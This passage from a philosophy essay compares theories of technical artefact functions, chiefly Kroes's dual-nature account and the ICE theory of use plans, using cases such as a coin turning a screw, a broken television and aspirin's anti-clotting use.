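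The theory in Peter McLaughlin's *What Functions Explain* (2001) is at the other extreme. On this theory, X is for φ-ing if some agent's beliefs and desires confer that function on it, regardless of X's capacities. McLaughlin writes that the conditions "presuppose neither the truth of the beliefs nor the rationality of the desires". De Ridder's glued matchsticks would be for travelling through space on this theory too.

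Kroes points out that this permissiveness can apply only to assignments. If the beliefs of people who *ascribe* functions were also unconstrained, any claim about what a thing is for would be as good as any other. Even if McLaughlin is right, the archaeologist can be wrong about an object's function, because she can be wrong about what its makers wanted.

### The telephone, the coin and the television

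A theory between these extremes would let assignments create functions only under certain conditions. The obvious condition is success. The second part of *Theories of Technical Functions* (2010) tests this condition on three cases to examine when an assignment makes an object a member of a function kind.

Successfully assigning a function to an object is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it an object of the corresponding kind. When someone tries and fails to use a telephone as a stapler, the telephone is not a stapler, which on its own suggests that the assignment has to succeed. But someone who switches on a television to watch a programme implicitly assigns it the function of producing pictures, and if the on/off switch is broken, that assignment fails too, yet the object is still a television, though a malfunctioning one. A person who drives a screw with a coin succeeds completely,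 but this does not make the coin a screwdriver.

The coin case is the stronger of the two counterexamples. In the television case, the viewer was not the first person to assign the set a function, and it may have worked for years. Someone who thinks success is necessary could therefore require only that some earlier assignment succeeded. This reply fails for a set that left the factory with a dead switch, since no assignment to it has ever succeeded. The defender would then have to point to other, working sets of the same design, which is plausible for televisions but impossible for a first prototype that fails, because no working version exists yet.

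Kroes suggests that the person who assigns a function may also have to know, or justifiably believe, that the object has the right capacity. This condition would distinguish the television from the telephone, because the viewer had good reason to expect pictures, while nobody has good reason to expect a telephone to staple. It could also give a function to a failed prototype whose designers had done their calculations carefully. But it does not distinguish the coin from the screwdriver, because whoever picks up the coin justifiably and correctly believes that it will turn the screw.

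### Objects that realise a design

Kroes bases his own theory on how engineers describe what they make. A factory cannot build an artefact if the drawings describe even one component only by its function, because nobody would know what to put there. Most engineering documents mix functional and structural description, and Kroes concludes that engineers think of artefacts as physical structures with functional properties.

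In Kroes's hybrid theory, an artefact's function depends ontologically on both human assignments and physical properties. Epistemically, a person is justified in calling an object a screwdriver based on justified beliefs that an individual or group has assigned it the function of driving screws and that it has the appropriate physical properties.

Kroes thinks structure does more than make it possible to assign a function. Stones already lying in a brook became stepping stones when somebody used them to cross. An engineered artefact, by contrast, is the physical realisation of a design, which specifies both its structure and its function. Kroes writes that these properties "together define the kind of technical artifact involved". This is a promising way to treat the difficult cases, though he does not develop it. The coin realises the design of a coin. The broken television has nearly all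 the structure its design specifies, and that design also specifies what the structure is for.

Taken literally, however, the proposal makes kinds too narrow. A ratchet screwdriver and a plain one realise different designs, but both are screwdrivers. *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, an article in *Dialectica*, raises a similar problem for Crawford Elder, who holds that the members of an artefact kind share a shape, a proper function and a history. Corkscrews vary so much in shape that "winged corkscrew" can be a kind on Elder's view but "corkscrew" cannot. Kroes could say that function defines the broad kind and design the narrow one. But then design no longer excludes the coin from the broad kind, and he again needs a condition on assignments to exclude it.

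Kroes calls his theory an outline and says that the "hard problem" of stating the conditions on assignments and physical properties remains to be solved. This is a large gap, because the theory depends entirely on those conditions to sort the telephone, the coin and the television. The outline does exclude any theory that relies on mental states alone or on capacities alone.

Kroes returned to the problem in *Technical Artefacts*, which combines a theory of technical functions with a theory of artefact kinds. Its third chapter treats proper functions and kinds together, building on his 2010 observation that the difference between being for φ-ing and being a φ-er is related to the difference between accidental and proper functions. Kroes also argues in the book that artefacts have inherent moral significance because of their dual nature.

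Kroes then wrote a chapter on kinds with his Delft colleague Maarten Franssen, *Artefact kinds, ontological criteria and forms of mind-dependence* (2014). *Artifact Concept Pluralism* groups it with Elder's work, as arguing that some artefact kinds have a mind-independent nature much as natural kinds do, while other writers list it among works that treat artefacts as dependent on intentions. These descriptions are compatible if people's intentions bring a kind into existence and its members then share a nature about which anyone can be wrong. In 2010 Kroes had cited a related point from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, that one group of people can make real discoveries about a kind of artefact as long as the kind does not depend on *that* group's beliefs, even if it depends on somebody's.

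### Too much function, or too little matter?

The dual nature thesis describes the intentional side of an artefact as its function. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, accepts that artefacts have an intentional side but argues that it includes much more than function. In 1983 the British firm W&T Avery introduced a shop scale, the Avery 1770, and immediately began redesigning it. The new model of 1986, the A600, did the same job with four main components instead of eight, and the assembly line could add all of them from above. The designers deliberately used fewer parts to lower the costs of purchasing, storage and assembly. A description of the scale's function and structure would include the four components but not the designers' reason for having four. Vaesen concludes that Kroes was wrong to say, in 2006, that a complete description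 of an artefact consists of its functional and structural features.

Kroes could include such aims in the function, so that the A600 is for both weighing goods and being easy to assemble. Vaesen thinks this would make the notion of function too broad to be useful. People want an electric shaver not to electrocute them, not to be as loud as an aeroplane and not to do many other things, and a description of its function cannot list them all. This seems right, and Kroes should give up the claim about complete descriptions. His account of what it is to have a function doesn't depend on it. Vaesen presents his argument as a complement to the Delft work, and Kroes and Meijers had acknowledged that the essays in their 2006 collection approached the dual nature of artefacts mainly through function.

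Vaccari (2011), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, argues that the programme neglects the material half of the duality. In his view, matter enters its theories only as a limit on what people can justifiably believe about an object. The designers it describes believe, check and decide, but they hardly seem to handle anything. In practice, designers can also get ideas from materials. Vaccari cites a study of furniture designers who went back and forth between concept and material, and he mentions text messaging, which began as a side capability of mobile phones. He also accuses the Delft philosophers of presenting claims about knowledge as claims about what exists. One of his examples is Kroes (2002), who moves from saying that talk of functions is meaningless outside a context of human action to saying that such a context is "constitutive" for a function.

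Much of Vaccari's evidence comes from the ICE theory, whose authors present it as a theory of justified belief. That evidence is weaker against Kroes's 2010 paper, which separates epistemic from ontological theories and bases functions on physical properties themselves rather than on beliefs about them. Kroes can also account for text messaging, because the phone network could carry messages before people assigned it that function. But Vaccari is right that the material half of the theory is less developed. Kroes does not say which physical properties count as appropriate, or what it is for a structure to "realise" a function.

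Vaccari also reports a more radical proposal by the metaphysician Stephen Mumford. If physical things have causal powers of their own, a structure may simply be an arrangement of functional elements, with no second, functional nature to explain. Kroes's steam engine example is a good reply, since the engine can both drive the pumps and warm the engine house, and its causal powers don't determine which of these is its function.

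### Functions in design software

Engineers want to represent functions formally, to search databases of designs and to use functions in computer-aided design. They have found this much harder than representing shapes and materials, and their textbooks disagree on what a function is. Kroes quotes one that defines it as "the intended transformation of inputs into outputs", and cites another that identifies it with processes inside the system. His theory would lead us to expect this difficulty, because it holds that a function rests partly on an assignment, and nobody has a formal treatment of assignments.

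He thinks the problem is smaller for components deep inside a machine, because engineers can often describe these by their inputs and outputs and ignore what users want. But intentions still matter to some extent even there. The chassis of a device is for holding its parts in place, and a program that represents it only as a physical barrier to movement leaves out that purpose. Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, explains such simplifications using five concepts that a full description needs: structure, behaviour, function, action and goal. A physicochemical description connects the first three and hides the users' actions and goals.

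In *Artifactual Functions*, Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2024) define artefactual functions for use in Basic Formal Ontology, a general scheme of categories. In their main example, someone shapes and dries a lump of clay so that it can hold liquid. The clay gains a new disposition through an act intended to produce it. They call this a "novel intentional disposition" and count it as one kind of artefactual function. If someone later decides to hold a door open with the pot, the pot gains no new capacity, because the dried clay was already solid enough. It gains only a role, which it can lose without any physical change when the user gives up the plan. They count this role as a second kind of function, but only while the pot is holding the door open.

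Toyoshima and colleagues do not cite Kroes, but their distinction between functions and roles gives the result he wanted for the coin. The makers of a screwdriver give it the capacity to turn screws so that it can be used for that purpose. The coin already has the capacity when somebody picks it up, so it gains only a role. However, the definitions use the terms "intentional act" and "goal" without analysing them further. The broken television also remains a problem, because a theory that makes its function a disposition faces the objection Kroes had raised with the defective copier. Toyoshima and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty about malfunction but do not resolve it.

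## Whose intentions count: the ICE theory, users and communities

Kroes holds that assignments help to create functions, but he does not say which assignments succeed. Houkes and Vermaas give explicit conditions, though these determine when someone is justified in ascribing a function to an object, not when the object has one. They start with what people do with artefacts and introduce functions later.

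### Use plans

A use plan is a series of actions, at least one of which involves handling an artefact, that somebody considers a means to a goal. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, give the example of drying one's hair with a blow-dryer. The user fetches the dryer, plugs it in, switches it on, moves it so that warm air flows over the hair, then switches it off, unplugs it and puts it back. Only some of the order matters. The hair has to be dry before the user unplugs the dryer, but the user can unplug it before switching it off. People may have several plans for one artefact, since a dryer can also heat a surface, and several plans for one goal, since a towel also dries hair.

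On this account, using an artefact means carrying out a use plan for it. A rational user wants to reach some goal and believes that the plan will achieve it, that the circumstances are suitable and that he has the necessary skills. Afterwards he compares the result with the goal, and may try again, give up the goal or choose another plan. Vermaas and Houkes are reconstructing what a rational user ought to have believed, without assuming that people go through these steps consciously. Their reconstruction does not use the word "function". In their example, John has to know how to dry his hair with the dryer, but he needs no opinion about its function. People can criticise a plan without finding fault with the artefact. *Use plans*, a later chapter on this approach, names effectiveness and efficiency as the main standards for judging plans.

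Designing, then, is mainly making and communicating use plans. A designer starts with the users' goal, or the nearest achievable one, and works out a plan for reaching it. If the plan needs an artefact that does not exist yet, she also describes the artefact and how to manufacture it, and checks that the description fits the plan. She then communicates the plan and sees whether users reach the goal by following it. Designers need to communicate the plan because people can seldom work it out from an object and a statement of its function. A crew could not run a new nuclear power station knowing only what it is made of and that it produces electricity.

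On this definition, many people count as designers. Houkes and Vermaas include Alexander Graham Bell, who developed the first telephone to help the hard of hearing. They also include the later engineers who adapted it for general communication, and even parents who use a telephone to listen in on their sleeping children.

### The three conditions

In 2003 Vermaas and Houkes defined an artefact's function as a physicochemical capacity that people believe it has and believe contributes to the goals of a use plan when someone carries out the plan. A function in this sense differs from a goal. The goal of John's plan is dry hair, while the dryer's function is to blow warm air. The definition also excludes by-products such as the sawdust a saw spreads, because sawdust is not normally a goal of plans for using saws. Proving a designer's skill is not a function of her laser-guided saw either, even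 if she hopes the saw will do so, because it is neither a physicochemical capacity of the saw nor a goal of its users' plan.

The ICE theory adds requirements about evidence and communication. Its letters stand for three older types of theory: intentional theories, on which people's intentions fix functions; Cummins's causal-role theory; and evolutionist theories, Houkes and Vermaas's name for etiological accounts such as Millikan's. The I comes first because Houkes and Vermaas regard their own theory as intentionalist. In a 2023 chapter, they argue that simply adding the three types together keeps their faults or creates new ones, and that a workable theory has to start from one type and correct it with elements of the others.

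Their book has separate definitions for designers and for users, which they merged at a symposium in 2011. van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, reproduce the merged version. Let *p* be a use plan for an item *x*, and let *A* be an account, meaning whatever theory or evidence is available. An agent *a* is justified in ascribing the physicochemical capacity to φ to *x* as a function, relative to *p* and *A*, if:

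- **I:** *a* believes that *x* has the capacity to φ, and that *p* leads to its goals partly because of this capacity;
- **C:** *a* can justify both beliefs on the basis of *A*;
- **E:** either *a* has communicated *p* to other agents and testified to these beliefs, or *a* has received *p* together with testimony that the designer holds them.

Condition I connects the function to somebody's goal, and so excludes the sawdust. Condition C excludes the spacecraft made of matchsticks, whose builder has the beliefs but nothing to support them. Amulets are harder to judge, because a wearer has usually heard from people she trusts that they work. Whether she meets condition C depends on how well that testimony supports her belief.

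Condition E brings in history, as evolutionist theories do, but the history can be as short as one design process. In a passage that van Eck and Weber quote, Houkes and Vermaas write that a completely new artefact, such as the first nuclear plant, can "straightaway be ascribed the capacity for which designers selected it". The condition still requires that a plan be communicated to someone, so Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, cannot meet it. The definition uses "if" and not "only if", which leaves open whether he could be justified in some other way.

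Malfunction looks like a problem for condition I. The owner of a television with a dead switch knows that it will not show pictures, so she seems not to believe that it has the capacity to show them. In their book's chapter on malfunctioning, Houkes and Vermaas distinguish having a capacity from exercising it. The television still has this capacity in the sense that a new switch would be enough to make it show pictures. This is plausible for the television, but less so for a light bulb with a broken filament, which nobody could repair.

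### Kroes's objection

Houkes and Vermaas claim that condition I makes functions depend on minds. In a note to his 2010 paper, Kroes objects that the condition mentions only beliefs about the object, which on his view cannot create functions. A chemist who justifiably calls sugar soluble also has beliefs about sugar, but nobody infers from this that solubility depends on minds. Kroes thinks the objection applies whether the theory is about justified belief or about what functions are. As a repair, he suggests assuming that designers assign the function when they select an object for its capacity. He places this selection in condition E.

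The objection is correct about the first belief in condition I, that *x* has the capacity to φ. But the second belief is about a plan and its goals, which wouldn't exist without people. Functions relative to a use plan therefore depend on minds. Houkes and Vermaas can accept Kroes's principle that beliefs don't create functions and still keep their conclusion.

Kroes was discussing the theory as it stood in 2006. The 2011 wording of condition E mentions communication and testimony but not selection, so the designer would have to assign the function earlier, when she chooses an object with the right capacity for her plan. This is a natural place for the assignment, since building a plan around an object is very close to what Kroes means by assigning it a function. This repair explains how functions depend on minds, but it doesn't distinguish a screwdriver from a coin used to turn a screw,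 because the person who picks up the coin also selects it for a capacity.

### Plans before functions

According to De Ridder, Kroes holds that artefacts have their functional properties essentially. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, deny that an account of what artefacts are can be based on functions. They characterise artefacts as objects embedded in use plans. One might prefer this view because a telephone can be used to help the hard of hearing, to communicate generally or to listen to a sleeping child. These uses belong to different plans, and it is hard to pick one as the telephone's essence.

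This difficulty affects Kroes less than someone who defines artefacts by function alone, because he holds that structural and functional properties *together* define a kind. The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, co-written by his colleague Franssen, supports him. A wire, a welding torch and a water jet can all cut, but none is a knife. "Cutter" is a purely functional kind, whereas a knife cuts on a particular principle that its designers know. The entry concludes that the kinds engineers work with are hardly ever purely functional.

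The remaining disagreement is about which notion explains the other. Van Eck and Weber ask why people produced the computer mouse. One answer is that Douglas Engelbart justifiably ascribed to it the function of indicating positions on a screen. A better answer describes his goal, his use plan, his evidence and the people he told, which makes the word "function" unnecessary. This favours Houkes and Vermaas. But van Eck and Weber also find that functions are indispensable for explaining why a device has failed, because they let an engineer leave out irrelevant causal detail.

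Components also make it harder to put plans before functions. The owner of a television has a plan for using the set but none for the capacitors inside it. In *Engineering, science and biology*, a chapter of their book, Houkes and Vermaas therefore allow a second type of description, the "functional role", which is based on physicochemical analysis and requires no use plan. Vermaas had found in *The physical connection* (2006) that the ICE theory can reproduce the engineers' view that a thing has its function because of its physical structure, but only for components. Plans therefore have a good claim to come first in explaining why people make and use an artefact, but someone repairing the television needs to know what functions its components have and may never think about the owner's plan.

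Some recent writers give functions an even smaller place. Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2026) base an ontology of artefacts on properties manifested in processes, partly because of the limits of function-based accounts, and they want it to cover artworks and amulets as well as screwdrivers. Vaccari and Parente (2026), in *Artefacts as Realizers*, treat artefacts as things that bring about "realizations", including unintended effects. On their view, an account of the Newcomen engine should include its warmth as much as its pumping. This is a useful correction for studying the effects of technology, but any theory must still explain why a mine owner would call the engine broken if it gave off heat but no longer pumped.

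### The second function of aspirin

Houkes and Vermaas include aspirin tablets in the list of artefacts at the start of their book. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 as a painkiller. Decades later, doctors began to prescribe small daily doses to people at risk of heart attacks, because aspirin also makes blood less likely to clot. It had this effect from the beginning. When did preventing clots become one of its functions, and who gave it that function?

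On Preston's theory, an aspirin tablet had the system function of preventing clots as soon as it prevented them in somebody's body, even if nobody knew. No one gave it this function. Preventing clots became a proper function of aspirin later, once companies were making it partly because earlier tablets had prevented clots. This change has no exact date, and no single doctor was responsible for it. The doctors' intentions mattered because they increased the demand for tablets.

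On the ICE theory, the first doctor to prescribe aspirin in this way designed a new use plan, in which people who are not in pain take a small dose every day. A doctor with only a hunch would have met condition I but not condition C. A doctor who had good evidence and explained the treatment to patients or colleagues would have met all three conditions, and different doctors could have done so in different years. Meanwhile, other people were still justified, relative to the older plan, in ascribing to aspirin the function of relieving pain. The theory gives a date for each person's justification but not for the function itself.

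Kroes's theory requires an assignment as well as suitable physical properties. Aspirin already had the properties, so its anti-clotting function began when somebody first used or prescribed it against clots. If that person was only guessing, it is less clear whether the function began then, because Kroes leaves open whether an assigner needs justified beliefs. He also doesn't settle whether the tablets had then become anti-clotting drugs or were still painkillers that a doctor was using against clots, as someone might use a coin to turn a screw. The low-dose tablets that companies later made for heart patients are more clearly anti-clotting drugs, because they realise a design that specifies the new function.

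The table compares the theories on the four tests, taking Preston's in its 1998 form.

| Test | Kroes | ICE theory | Preston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper and accidental functions | No definite verdict: he states no condition that keeps the coin from being a screwdriver | Passes if there is a way to identify the proper use plan | Passes: proper functions need a history of reproduction |
| Malfunction | No definite verdict: he does not say which physical properties a broken television must keep | Passes if broken things keep capacities they cannot exercise | Passes for copies of things that worked |
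| Physical support | Passes: the object needs appropriate physical properties | Passes: condition C requires justification | Passes: requires a present capacity or predecessors that worked |
| New artefacts | Passes for prototypes that work; no definite verdict on those that fail | Passes if the designers have good evidence | A working prototype has only a system function; a failed one has no function |

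The ICE theory's result on the first test needs more explanation. Houkes and Vermaas connect proper functions with proper use plans, but a plan cannot be proper merely because a designer made it, since Bell, the later engineers and the listening parents all count as designers. Preston's 2003 complaint that intentionalists cannot adequately separate proper from accidental functions has most force here. An obvious suggestion is that a plan becomes proper when a community accepts it, but then the intentions of individual designers would not settle whether a plan is proper.

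### Communities

Schyfter's *The bootstrapped artefact* (2009) proposed a collectivist account of artefacts, their functions and the norms that apply to them. "Bootstrapping" is a sociologist's term for the way shared beliefs can create what they are about, as with Searle's banknotes. If functions work like this, a coin is not a screwdriver because people do not collectively treat coins as screwdrivers, however often one person turns a screw with a coin.

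Kroes can accept much of this. He already allows that a social group may assign a function, and a group may also set the standard that separates a poor screwdriver from scrap. But he cannot accept that agreement is enough to give an object a function. If everyone in an office agreed that the telephone was a stapler, it still couldn't staple paper. A collectivist may answer that acceptance means an established practice, and that no practice of stapling with telephones would last. That is true, but the practice would fail because of what telephones can physically do, which is the other half of Kroes's theory.

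Amulets are a better case for the collectivist, because the practice of wearing them has lasted even though they do not work. Koslicki and Massin (2025), in *Artifact-Functions*, consider such "faith-based" artefacts, along with placebos, within an approach that bases functions on capacities. Such a theory could appeal to another capacity that the object does have; an amulet may, for instance, calm its wearer. But the wearer wants protection, and she might well take the amulet off if she learned that it could only calm her.

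Aspirin supports part of Eaton's case against makers' intentions, since its first makers were not thinking of preventing clots. But the doctors who introduced the new treatment did intend to prevent clots, as did the companies that made tablets for it, so the example does not show that intentions are irrelevant. Kroes can agree with Eaton that the first maker has no final authority over what a thing is for, because his theory does not prevent later people from assigning further functions. He would disagree with a historical account that left out what those later people were trying to do. A historical theory might also cover both organisms and artefacts, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is still no broadly accepted account of function that does so.

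Communities may also determine who can assign a function. In Kroes's comparison, a signature creates a firm only if the right person gives it in the right circumstances. *Designed things technical functions and speech act theory* develops a similar comparison from J. L. Austin's work on how people do things by speaking. Austin distinguished the content of an utterance, the act performed in making it, and its further effects on other people. The paper uses these distinctions to explain how both individual and conventional uses can deviate from an artefact's function. If even a conventional use can deviate, a community does not change an artefact's function merely by habitually using it differently.

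Juvshik, in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, proposes that either a maker's intention or a group's collective acceptance can be enough to make something an artefact of a certain kind, and that often both are present. Kroes could adopt this as a condition on who can make assignments, and it would give the right result in his three test cases. The person with the coin did not make it, and no group accepts coins as screwdrivers. Neither the telephone's makers nor its users in general regard it as a stapler. The broken television is still a television because its makers intended it to be one and everybody accepts it as one. Kroes would still need his requirement about physical properties, because the builder of the matchstick spacecraft is a maker with a clear intention.

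Two problems would remain. The maker of a failed prototype intends it to work, but Kroes would still have to say how close its structure must come to that of a working one. The second problem again involves the coin. Manufacturers put wide slots in the screws of some battery covers and camera mounts so that people can turn them with a coin. Everyone involved accepts coins as things for turning those screws, and the manufacturers rely on this, but a coin is still not a screwdriver. Collective acceptance can make a thing *for* driving screws without making it a screwdriver, unless the group accepts it as belonging to that kind. A theory of kinds then has to explain what people are accepting when they accept something as a screwdriver.
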